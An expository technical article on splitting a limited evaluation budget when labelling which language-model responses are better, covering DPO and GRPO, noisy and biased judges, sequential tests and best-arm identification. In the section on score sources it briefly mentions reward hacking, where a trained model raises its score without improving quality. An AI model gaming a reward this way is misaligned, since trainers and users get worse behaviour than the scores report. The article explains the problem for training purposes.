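# Allocating a sampling budget to tell better model responses from worse ones

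## The problem: noisy scores, many responses and a limited budget

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different responses, and one may be much better than the other. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text. In much of the training that follows, they sample several responses to a prompt, find out which ones are better, and adjust the model to make responses like those more likely.

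*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training on feedback as a loop. The model generates responses, a source of feedback scores them, an algorithm updates the model, and the updated model generates the next batch. The feedback can come from people, other AI models, or outcomes that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Each update changes what the model generates next, so an error in the scores can also affect later rounds.

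The hard part is finding out which responses are better. Most scores are noisy, meaning a second reading of the same response could give a different score, and every reading uses compute. A trainer with a fixed budget can score many responses roughly or a few carefully.

### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO for short, that learns from pairs. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. The statement that the first is better than the second is a preference label. Training lowers this loss:

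$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen reference model, normally the version from which training started. The shift $s(y)$ is therefore positive when training has made the response more likely. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stay to the reference. In words: the loss falls when the winner has gained more probability than the loser, relative to the frozen model. (Only the difference counts. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, notes that in practice both probabilities often drop and the loser's drops further.)

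Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and works on more than two responses at a time. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses, gives each one a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

That is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 responses out of 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (If all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.)

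Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation and use only the reward minus the mean. Lambert explains that the division gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. This bias may be useful when only one response in the group has solved a hard problem.

### Where the scores come from

From here on, a candidate is one of several full or partial responses to the same prompt that a trainer compares. An evaluation is one noisy measurement of a candidate's quality. Evaluations commonly come from four sources, which differ in how much of the evidence the model itself produces.

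An exact checker is a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the response's code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with such checkers on mathematics, coding and logic. The company did not use learned scoring models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality doesn't. An exact checker's verdict doesn't come from the model that wrote the response, so it counts as a gold label, which is a label based on a reference answer, a program, a proof checker or an expert.

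Checkers need a finished answer, so to score a partial response, such as the first three steps of a proof, a trainer can let the model finish it several times and count the successes. A rollout is one run of the model from a given starting point to the end. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines the value of a partial response as the probability of eventual success under the current model, and estimates it by the share of rollouts that succeed. The label usually comes from both the model, which produces the continuations, and a checker, which decides whether each one succeeded. When there is no reference answer to check against, the label comes entirely from the model.

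Many tasks have no checkable answer, so trainers can use a judge model instead. They give a language model the question, two responses and some instructions, and ask which response is better. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more and one AI verdict less than a cent. DeepSeek-AI built 66,000 preference pairs for its general-purpose training, using its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It collected four verdicts on each pair, shuffling the order of the responses because judges tend to favour a position. It then averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs whose scores differed by one point or less.

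The last source is a vote, in which the trainer samples many answers to one question, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the responses that agree with it. The majority answer can be more accurate than a single answer. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 77.9% accuracy for single answers from its first reasoning model and 86.7% for the majority answer.

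A self-generated label comes from the model in training, or a copy of it, without any human or external check. Votes among the model's own answers are self-generated, and so are its verdicts when it acts as its own judge. A verdict from another model isn't strictly self-generated, but the two models may well miss the same errors, and DeepSeek-V3 was closely related to the model it helped to train.

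### Two kinds of error

The gap is the difference in true quality between the best candidate and another one. Two kinds of error can hide it.

Sampling error shrinks as the trainer draws more evaluations, but systematic error remains however many evaluations come from the same source. Suppose a judge favors long answers and picks the worse of two responses 60% of the time. Drawing more verdicts from this judge makes the label more stable but also more likely to be wrong, since the majority is wrong 68% of the time with 5 verdicts and 85% of the time with 25.

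Lambert's rule of thumb, which fits the distinction, is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". He also mentions the common trick of running the judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output. This eliminates the scatter between verdicts but leaves the bias toward long answers, which is harder to notice when the verdicts no longer disagree.

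Trainers sometimes deliberately accept systematic error to reduce sampling error. *ProAct* (2026) trains models to play games. A model with 4 billion parameters needed 3 to 6 seconds to produce a single move, so rolling out whole games to value one position was far too slow. *ProAct* instead used a random player to finish the games, which allowed over 1,000 rollouts in under 3 seconds in the puzzle game 2048. The resulting average has very little sampling error, but it measures how well a random player would do from that position, which differs systematically from how well the model would do.

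Rollouts from the same starting point can also be less informative than the usual arithmetic implies. That arithmetic assumes they are independent, but *The Critical Horizon* warns that they are correlated in practice, which limits how much information extra rollouts can add.

### The budget

For one round of labelling, the cost in evaluations is a product:

$$\text{evaluations} = \text{prompts} \times \text{candidates per prompt} \times \text{evaluations per candidate}$$

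Breadth is the number of prompts or candidates the budget covers, and depth is the number of samples or evaluations each one receives. With a fixed budget, increasing one requires reducing the other.

Horizon is how far a rollout runs before the trainer scores it. DeepSeek-AI cut responses off at 32,768 tokens for most of the training of its first reasoning model and at 65,536 afterwards. A longer horizon means each rollout uses more compute, but it doesn't change the number of rollouts per candidate.

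In GRPO with an exact checker, checking a response again gives the same result, so the last factor is 1 and the product is the number of prompts times the group size. Each response is a sample of how the model does on that prompt, and the group's mean estimates the model's success rate there, so the depth per prompt is the group size. DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, which makes 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

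Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, also measure the compute for a whole GRPO run as prompts per step times group size times update steps. They count in rollouts because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate during training. The product is only a rough measure of compute, partly because, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out, a new prompt needs a pass over its own text before any response can start, and further rollouts on the same prompt reuse that work.

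Standard GRPO splits the budget evenly across prompts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that this treats all prompts as equally informative, which they very likely aren't.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two partial responses to the same problem. The model reaches a correct answer 60% of the time when it continues from the first and 50% of the time when it continues from the second. A trainer who doesn't know these rates runs the same number of rollouts from each and labels the one with more correct answers as better.

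*Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026) gives a general bound on the error of such estimates. With $m$ independent rollouts, each scored between 0 and 1, the error exceeds $\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2m)}$ with probability at most $\eta$. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.68 for 4 rollouts, 0.34 for 16 and 0.17 for 64, so even with 64 rollouts it is wider than the gap of 0.10. The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for any pair of success rates. For this pair, the exact probability that the second response does at least as well as the first is easy to compute. Each response's number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so one adds up the probabilities of all outcomes in which this happens.

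| Rollouts per candidate | Tie | Worse one ahead | Worse one looks at least as good | Pairs covered by 6,400 rollouts | Right labels | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 52.3% | 800 | 381 | 207 |
| 16 | 12.0% | 22.6% | 34.6% | 200 | 131 | 45 |
| 64 | 3.7% | 10.9% | 14.6% | 50 | 43 | 5 |

With 4 rollouts each, the worse of two responses looks at least as good as the better one more than half the time. With 64 rollouts each, this still happens about one time in seven.

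The right-hand columns apply the same arithmetic to a trainer who has 6,400 rollouts and many pairs like this one, and who discards ties. Shallow labelling yields nearly nine times as many correct labels as deep labelling (381 against 43), but 35% of its labels are wrong, against 11% for deep labelling. Which dataset trains the better model depends on how much damage a wrong label does, and the table doesn't measure that.

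The direction of the damage is clear enough: a wrong label makes training reinforce the worse response. In DPO the winner and the loser change places, so the update pushes the worse response up and the better one down. There is an extra twist. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update gives most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the other way round. Say the model has already learned to favour the better response, so that the expression inside $\sigma$ would equal 2 for the correct label. A correctly labelled pair then gets a weight of 0.12 and a mislabelled one 0.88. The better the model has learned the right order, the harder a wrong label pulls against it. (Some variants of DPO soften this by assuming that a certain share of the labels is wrong.)

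In GRPO, an error in scoring one response also changes the advantages of the others in its group. In the earlier example of 16 responses with 4 correct, if the scorer wrongly passes a fifth, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.48. The 4 correct responses get the same advantage, down from +1.73.

In this example, choosing the 50% response over the 60% one lowers the success rate on that problem by only ten percentage points. Sampling error mostly causes mistakes between responses this close in quality, but systematic error can rank a bad response above a good one even when the gap between them is large.

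### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical theory gives the number of evaluations needed to detect a given gap between responses. It also gives the number a trainer can save with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each sample and stops when there is enough. The theory's guarantees usually assume that evaluations are independent and correct on average, so they cover only sampling error. Calculations and simulations extend the theory to whole budgets, but they include only the noise their designers chose.

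Experiments on stored answers use real model output instead of assumed noise. Researchers sample a large number of answers once, save them, and replay different stopping rules on the same collection. This lets them compare the rules' accuracy and use of computation fairly, with little additional computation, but they don't train a model on the labels. Audits compare judges' verdicts or rollout-based labels with gold labels, which is the most direct way to see systematic error. However, gold labels tend to be unavailable where people most want to use a judge.

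Reports from large labelling pipelines describe what developers chose to do and the resources it took, but seldom the alternative they rejected. Finding out whether better labels, or more of them, lead to a better model requires training runs, and a clean comparison takes a lot of computing. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to map how to split the sampling budget for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

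## Theory: how many samples separate two responses

With 64 rollouts from each response, the worse response in the worked example looked at least as good as the better one about one time in seven. Reducing this to one time in twenty takes about 140 rollouts each. If the success rates were 55% and 50% instead of 60% and 50%, it would take about 560 each.

### Halving the gap quadruples the cost

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 explains this pattern. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for independent random variables, each confined to a range from $a_i$ to $b_i$. If $S$ is their sum, then for any $t > 0$

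$$P\big(S - E[S] \ge t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2}\right)$$

To apply it, run $n$ rollouts from each of two responses and score every rollout 0 or 1. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the true success rates, and let $S$ be the worse response's successes minus the better one's. On average $S$ equals $-n\Delta$. The worse response looks at least as good only if $S$ reaches zero, which is a deviation of $t = n\Delta$. There are $2n$ scores, each with a range of 1, so the sum in the denominator is $2n$ and

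$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp(-n\Delta^2), \qquad \text{which is at most } \delta \text{ once } n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For a gap of 0.10 and an allowed error of 5%, this gives 300 rollouts per response. Halving the gap to 0.05 raises the number to about 1,200, and halving it again raises it to about 4,800. Lowering the allowed error has a much smaller effect. At a gap of 0.10, an error of 1% requires 461 rollouts per response, and an error of 0.25% requires about 600, twice as many as an error of 5%.

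The square appears because the better response's expected lead, $n\Delta$, grows in proportion to $n$, while the random scatter in that lead grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The lead can be distinguished from the scatter when $n\Delta$ exceeds some multiple of $\sqrt{n}$, which requires $n$ to exceed some multiple of $1/\Delta^2$.

The constant in the formula is conservative, so it gives 300 rollouts per response when 140 are enough. The exponential is only an upper bound on the chance of a large deviation, and the true chance is well below it. With 300 rollouts each, the actual error rate is about 0.7%, not 5%. The formula also doesn't account for how noisy the scores are. This matters little for success rates of 60% and 50%, where the noise is close to its maximum, but scores are less noisy when success rates are near 0 or 1. For rates of 12% and 2%, which are also 0.10 apart, about 40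 rollouts each are enough.

A cleverer procedure can improve the constant but not the square. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, studied the problem of finding the better of two options from noisy readings. They give lower limits that hold for every procedure, and these also grow as $1/\Delta^2$ when the success rates stay away from 0 and 1. They also found that for outcomes scored 0 or 1 a trainer gains little by splitting the samples unevenly between the two options. (With normally distributed scores of unequal noisiness, the noisier option should get more.)

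The number of verdicts needed from a judge depends on its margin over a coin flip, $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability that it picks the better response. By the same inequality, the chance that a vote of $n$ verdicts fails to favor the better response is at most $\exp(-2n(p-\tfrac12)^2)$. A judge that picks the better response 60% of the time has a margin of 0.10, so 150 verdicts are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

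The true requirement is again lower. The usual normal approximation gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} = 64.9$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. The exact binomial error is 5.1% with 65 verdicts and 4.8% with 67.

### Wald's sequential test

A vote of fixed size uses as many verdicts on an obvious pair as on a close one. If the first ten verdicts all go to the same response, the other 55 will rarely change the result. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that stops early when the verdicts are lopsided.

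Call the responses A and B, and keep the judge that picks the better one 60% of the time. If A is better, each verdict goes to A with probability 0.6. If B is better, that probability is 0.4. The test tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdicts so far if A is better, divided by their probability if B is better. *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a tutorial with code, sets out the procedure, which for this judge and 5% error in either direction goes as follows:

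1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. Draw a verdict. Multiply the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 if it favors A, and by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 if it favors B.
3. If the ratio is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, stop and label A better. If it is at most 1/19, stop and label B better. Otherwise draw again.

The thresholds can be set without knowing how long the test will run. *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) gives a short proof. Every sequence of verdicts that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable if A is better as if B is better. Summing the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the chance of labelling A better when it is worse is at most 1/19 of the chance of labelling it better when it is better. Combining this with the mirror-image argument for the other threshold shows that the error can't exceed 1/20.

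The expected length follows from Wald's equation, which sets the expected total of a randomly stopped sum equal to the mean of one term times the expected number of terms. Since A's verdicts and B's verdicts cancel, the ratio is just $1.5^k$, where $k$ is A's lead. It reaches 19 at a lead of $\ln 19/\ln 1.5 = 7.26$. If A is better, its lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per verdict on average. The test ends at +7.26 with probability 0.95 and at −7.26 with probability 0.05, so

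$$E[N] \approx \frac{0.95 \times 7.26 - 0.05 \times 7.26}{0.2} = 32.7$$

A lead of 7.26 verdicts can't occur, so in practice the test stops at a lead of 8. For a whole-number lead $k$, the error is exactly $1/(1 + 1.5^k)$, and the test takes $k(1 - 2 \times \text{error})/0.2$ verdicts on average.

| Rule | Wrong labels | Average verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed vote of 67 | 4.8% | 67 |
| Fixed vote of 77 | 3.8% | 77 |
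| Stop at a lead of 7 | 5.5% | 31.1 |
| Stop at a lead of 8 | 3.8% | 37.0 |

Stopping at a lead of 8 takes slightly less than half as many verdicts, on average, as a fixed vote with the same error. But about 11% of these pairs are still undecided after 66 verdicts.

*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates how the saving varies in an idealized version of the test where evidence arrives continuously. With equal error limits in both directions, the saving is between 36% and 75%. It is 41% at an allowed error of 20%, 51% at 5% and 58% at 1%. A saving of 70% would require an allowed error of about 2 in 10 million. The size of the gap doesn't affect these percentages, because the lengths of both kinds of test scale with $1/\Delta^2$. No other test with the same error limits can have a lower average length than the sequential test, apart from small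 effects of the evidence jumping past a threshold.

All of this assumes that the trainer knows the judge's 60% in advance, but the margin is usually unknown and varies from pair to pair.

### Why repeated checking inflates the error

The p-value in an ordinary significance test is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the judge has no preference. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the trainer tests once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. A trainer who doesn't know the margin might instead test after every verdict and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, but each additional test is another chance for a false alarm.

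Testing after every verdict pushes the false-alarm rate above 5% by the ninth verdict. Suppose the judge has no preference, and the trainer uses an exact two-sided test at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result. The earliest such result is six identical verdicts in a row, which happens 3.1% of the time. The next possible stopping point is a score of 8 to 1 after nine verdicts, which adds 2.3%.

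Medical statisticians worked on this problem for decades, because investigators want to look at a clinical trial's results while it is still running. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports McPherson's result that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that bringing it back to 5% requires a threshold of 1.07% at each look. That remedy works only if the investigator fixes the number of looks in advance. With unlimited looks, the false-alarm rate goes to 100%. An ordinary test calls a lead significant after $n$ coin flips when it exceeds about $1.96\sqrt{n}$, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, even a fair coin's lead will eventually cross that line.

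Websites that compare two versions of a page have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) calls the usual p-values "wholly unreliable" when users monitor them continuously. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) resembles the judging case because each simulated respondent picks one of two profiles at random. Testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, severely inflated the false positive rate with ordinary p-values, but the rate stayed below 5% with p-values designed for continuous monitoring.

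### Tests that remain valid at every look

Such anytime-valid methods control the error no matter when sampling stops. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains one family of them as betting. A bettor wagers against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the judge has no preference. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes 20% of current wealth on A before each verdict. A verdict for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a verdict for B multiplies it by 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth stays at 1 after every verdict. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, and an e-process as the version that runs through time. Multiplying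 successive e-values produces an e-process if each is valid given what came before.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses to compare models. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A trainer can therefore check the wealth after every verdict and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. To label pairs in either direction, the trainer can add a second bettor who backs B and label the pair in favor of the response whose bettor reaches 20 first.

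With the 60% judge this takes about 150 verdicts on average, against 37 for Wald's test. The reason is the $1/\Delta^2$ law again. Wald's test only has to tell 60% from 40%, because the trainer has ruled out everything between. The bettors have to tell 60% from 50%, which is half the distance and so costs about four times as much. Kaufmann and colleagues found the same factor for normally distributed scores. When the two means are known, Wald's test needs on average a quarter of the samples of a fixed-size test, for small error limits. When they are unknown, that advantage disappears. (The fixed vote of 67 isn't a way around this, since the trainer needs to know the 60% to choose the number 67.)

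What the trainer gets in return is a guarantee that holds for any margin. A confidence sequence shows this most clearly. It is a series of intervals, one after each sample, that all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several. One of them, rescaled for verdicts scored 0 or 1, is the share of verdicts for A plus or minus

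$$w_n = \frac{1}{2n}\sqrt{(n+\rho)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n+\rho}{\alpha^2 \rho}\right)}$$

The trainer picks $\rho$ in advance to make the interval narrowest around the expected sample size, then draws verdicts until the interval excludes one half. By symmetry, the probability of a wrong label is at most $\alpha/2$, so $\alpha = 0.10$ matches the 5% error used above. With $\rho = 30$, the half-width is 0.30 after 30 verdicts, 0.14 after 100 and 0.046 after 1,000. At 100 verdicts, that is 1.7 times the half-width of an ordinary 90% interval, because this interval must stay valid whenever the trainer checks it. Howard and colleagues compute a version numerically that stays within a factor of two of the ordinary interval's width across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

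### Near-ties

The next table compares the lead-of-8 rule with this confidence sequence when the judge's true margin differs from the assumed one. The last column gives the number of verdicts needed for the half-width to shrink to the margin, which is roughly when the sequence should identify the better response.

| Judge picks the better response | Lead of 8: wrong labels | Lead of 8: average verdicts | Confidence sequence: verdicts |
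| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 13 | 30 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 20 | 55 |
| 60% | 3.8% | 37 | 191 |
| 55% | 16.7% | 53 | 825 |
| 51% | 42.1% | 63 | about 28,700 |
| 50% (exact tie) | no correct label | 64 | usually never stops |

When two responses are nearly tied, the lead-of-8 rule stops fairly soon and gives a label barely more accurate than a coin flip, with no sign that it is unreliable. The confidence sequence maintains its guaranteed error rate but can use the entire sampling budget on one pair that hardly matters.

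Near-ties are common when people compare language models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. An ordinary statistical test left four of the pairs unresolved, and an anytime-valid test left five. Responses sampled from one model to the same prompt could easily be even closer.

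One remedy is an indifference zone, in which the trainer decides in advance that margins below some size don't matter and accepts either label for them. The lead-of-8 rule already works this way, with a zone from 40% to 60%. It keeps the average number of verdicts down, but some pairs still need many. Of exact ties, 35% are still undecided after 66 verdicts and 2.6% after 200. The zone also makes sense only if a wrong label on a close pair does little harm. But a plain preference label doesn't record that the two responses are nearly equal in quality, so DPO would treat the pair like any other.

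A cap on the number of verdicts per pair limits the worst case. With a cap of 66, the lead-of-8 rule averages 34 verdicts on the 60% pairs and leaves 11% of those pairs undecided. The trainer could label the undecided pairs by whichever response is ahead, but that label would be wrong for 20% of the ones that aren't tied.

Discarding the undecided pairs avoids these extra errors. The likelihood ratio depends only on the lead, so a pair that finishes late is as reliable as one that finishes early, and the error among finished 60% pairs stays at 3.8% whatever the cap. Discarding loses only 11% of the 60% pairs and removes 35% of exact ties, but the other 65% of ties still get a random label. The confidence sequence would label at most 10% of ties, but each discarded tie would use its full allowance of verdicts.

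For a trainer with plenty of pairs, a low cap with discarding looks like the best of these options, because the verdicts it saves can go to pairs with larger margins. DeepSeek-AI dropped pairs whose average scores were close, which is a fixed-size version of the same idea. However, discarding close pairs tilts the dataset toward easy comparisons. If pairs are scarce, or the close ones are the most useful for training, an indifference zone wastes less.

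Another way to limit the number of samples is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever response it favors. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this for model evaluations with Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which values are likely. It relies on the principle that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. This holds if the prior is correct. A trainer whose prior assumes larger gaps than the pairs really have will be overconfident about many near-ties, and stopping as soon as the posterior looks decisive will select for those cases.

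### What these results assume about a judge

The calculations assume that draws are independent, that their source stays the same, and that their mean reflects true quality. Rollouts scored by an exact checker satisfy these assumptions fairly well if the aim is to measure the current model's success rate, but scores from a judge model can violate all three.

Independence fails most clearly at temperature 0, where the judge repeats its first verdict. The test then stops after eight calls with a lead of 8, although the trainer has learned nothing since the first call. Verdicts can also depend on one another less visibly, for example when they share a prompt template. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read stock-price charts, treats each block of related scores as a single bet. This restores the guarantee if the blocks are independent of each other, but it leaves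 far fewer observations.

The source changes if a provider updates the judge during labelling, or if the model in training judges its own responses and changes with every update. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that both such drift and choosing the next item based on earlier results can invalidate a stopping decision. The confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues remain valid under some of these conditions, since they require neither independence nor a constant mean. They cover the running average of each verdict's expected value given the past, but if the judge drifts, that average may not describe the judge at any particular moment.

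The third assumption matters most because no stopping rule can test it. With the earlier judge that favors long answers and picks the worse response 60% of the time, the lead-of-8 rule still stops after 37 verdicts on average, but it gives the wrong label 96% of the time.

The calculations also assume that the judge prefers the better response 60% of the time over repeated verdicts on one pair. A developer who measures a judge against gold labels usually learns the share of pairs it gets right, which is a different quantity. If that share is 60% and the judge always gives the same answer on a given pair, a trainer who uses that 60% in Wald's test will expect 3.8% wrong labels and get 40%.

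## Theory: finding the best of many candidates across many prompts

With more than two responses to a prompt, a trainer has to decide which ones to keep evaluating as well as when to stop. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after slot machines, which were once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several identical-looking machines and wants to find the one with the highest average payout in as few plays as possible. In training, each response is a machine and each evaluation is one play. Jamieson and Nowak date the problem to the 1950s in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*.

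### Fixed confidence, fixed budget and the difficulty H

Tiwari (2023), in *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling*, distinguishes two versions of the problem. With fixed confidence, the trainer sets an error limit $\delta$ and looks for a procedure that returns the best candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$ in as few evaluations as possible. With a fixed budget, the trainer sets the number of evaluations $T$ and tries to maximize the probability of returning the best candidate. The sequential tests of the previous section are fixed-confidence methods for two candidates, but a labelling run usually has a fixed budget.

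In both versions the difficulty depends mainly on one number. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best candidate and candidate $i$, then

$$H = \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Ruling out one inferior candidate takes a number of evaluations proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$, and $H$ sums this quantity over all the inferior candidates. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos showed in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010) that the number of evaluations needed to find the best candidate is of order $H$, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

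Suppose a prompt has eight candidates. The best one succeeds 60% of the time, the runner-up 50%, and the other six 20%. The runner-up contributes $1/0.1^2 = 100$ to $H$ and the other six contribute 6.25 each, so $H$ is 137.5. Audibert and colleagues also count the best candidate, because it needs as many evaluations as the runner-up, so their total is 237.5.

An even split gives all eight candidates as many evaluations as each of the closest pair needs, so its total scales with $8 \times 100 = 800$, more than three times the total for adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling saves evaluations by giving few to the six weak candidates. If all seven inferior candidates succeeded 50% of the time, the total would be 800 for both methods.

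The trainer doesn't know the gaps in advance, so a procedure has to identify the weak candidates as it uses the budget.

### Races and successive elimination

One solution is to evaluate all candidates in parallel and drop each one when it is clearly behind. Maron and Moore used this method in *Hoeffding Races* to choose among predictive models without testing every model on every data point. Each round tests all remaining models on one more random point and updates an interval around each model's average error. The method drops a model when the lower end of that model's interval is above the upper end of the leader's.

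The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. To allow for repeated checks, Maron and Moore divide the permitted probability of error by the number of models times the number of test points, which widens the intervals only moderately. The best model is then guaranteed to remain in the race with at least the chosen probability, which was 99% in their experiments.

Their results show how much the savings depend on the gaps. In a robot-control problem with 95 models and 972 test points, testing every model on every point would have taken 92,340 queries. The race used 15,637 queries and left six models. In a problem about predicting pool shots, 75 of the 95 models were still in the race when the test points ran out, and the saving was only 10%.

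Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave a version for an unlimited supply of samples, called successive elimination. After $t$ evaluations of each surviving candidate, it computes

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(cnt^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates at the start and $c$ is a constant greater than 4. It drops every candidate whose average is at least $2\alpha_t$ below the leader's and continues until one remains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this is the best candidate, and the number of evaluations is at most a constant times the sum of $\ln(n/(\delta\Delta_i))/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior candidates. Apart from the logarithm, that sum is $H$.

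In the example with eight candidates, taking $c = 5$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the six weak candidates typically drop out after about 475 evaluations each and the runner-up after about 10,000. The total is about 23,000, against 80,000 if all eight stayed until the end. The saving is about what $H$ predicts, but 23,000 evaluations is far more than a trainer would use on one prompt. The formula's intervals are wider than the proof requires, and narrowing them by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ would roughly halve the total. Most of the remaining evaluations are needed for a guarantee that holds at every check and for any gaps.

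Settling for a good candidate instead of the best one can save many evaluations. Even-Dar and colleagues describe a variant that stops when the remaining candidates have had enough evaluations to ensure that the leader is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They also introduced median elimination, which has the same aim but drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates in each round. In the worst case, the number of evaluations it needs grows more slowly with the number of candidates, because a round succeeds as long as some near-best candidate finishes above the median.

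With eight candidates, a margin of 0.10 and an error limit of 5%, the first round of median elimination alone takes about 245,000 evaluations. Sampling all eight equally, the simplest method in the same paper, takes about 18,500 in total. Because of the constants, median elimination takes fewer evaluations than equal sampling at this margin and error limit only when there are more than $10^{31}$ candidates.

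### Successive rejects and sequential halving

The next two procedures start from a fixed budget and work out when to drop candidates. They need no intervals and no error limit.

Successive rejects, from Audibert and colleagues, drops one of $K$ candidates in each of $K-1$ phases. Each phase evaluates all remaining candidates equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average over all its evaluations so far. The schedule is fixed in advance so that, by the end of a phase that starts with $s$ candidates, each of them has had a number of evaluations proportional to $1/s$. With eight candidates and 240 evaluations, the first candidate is dropped after 14 evaluations, the next five after 15, 18, 21, 27 and 35, and the last two get 53 each.

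The guarantee is

$$P(\text{error}) \le \frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{T-K}{L\,H_2}\right), \qquad L = \frac12 + \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac1i, \qquad H_2 = \max_{i \ge 2} \frac{i}{\Delta_{(i)}^2}$$

where $\Delta_{(i)}$ is the gap of the $i$-th best candidate. $H_2$ is a close relative of $H$ that depends on the hardest stage of the elimination instead of the sum. In the example it is $2 \times 100 = 200$, and the bound falls to 5% only at about 2,800 evaluations, several times more than the procedure really needs.

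Audibert and colleagues also proved that no procedure can do much better in general, even one that starts with the full list of success rates and only has to match them to the candidates. In simulations of seven problems with 4 to 30 candidates, successive rejects made fewer errors than both an even split and Hoeffding races on every problem.

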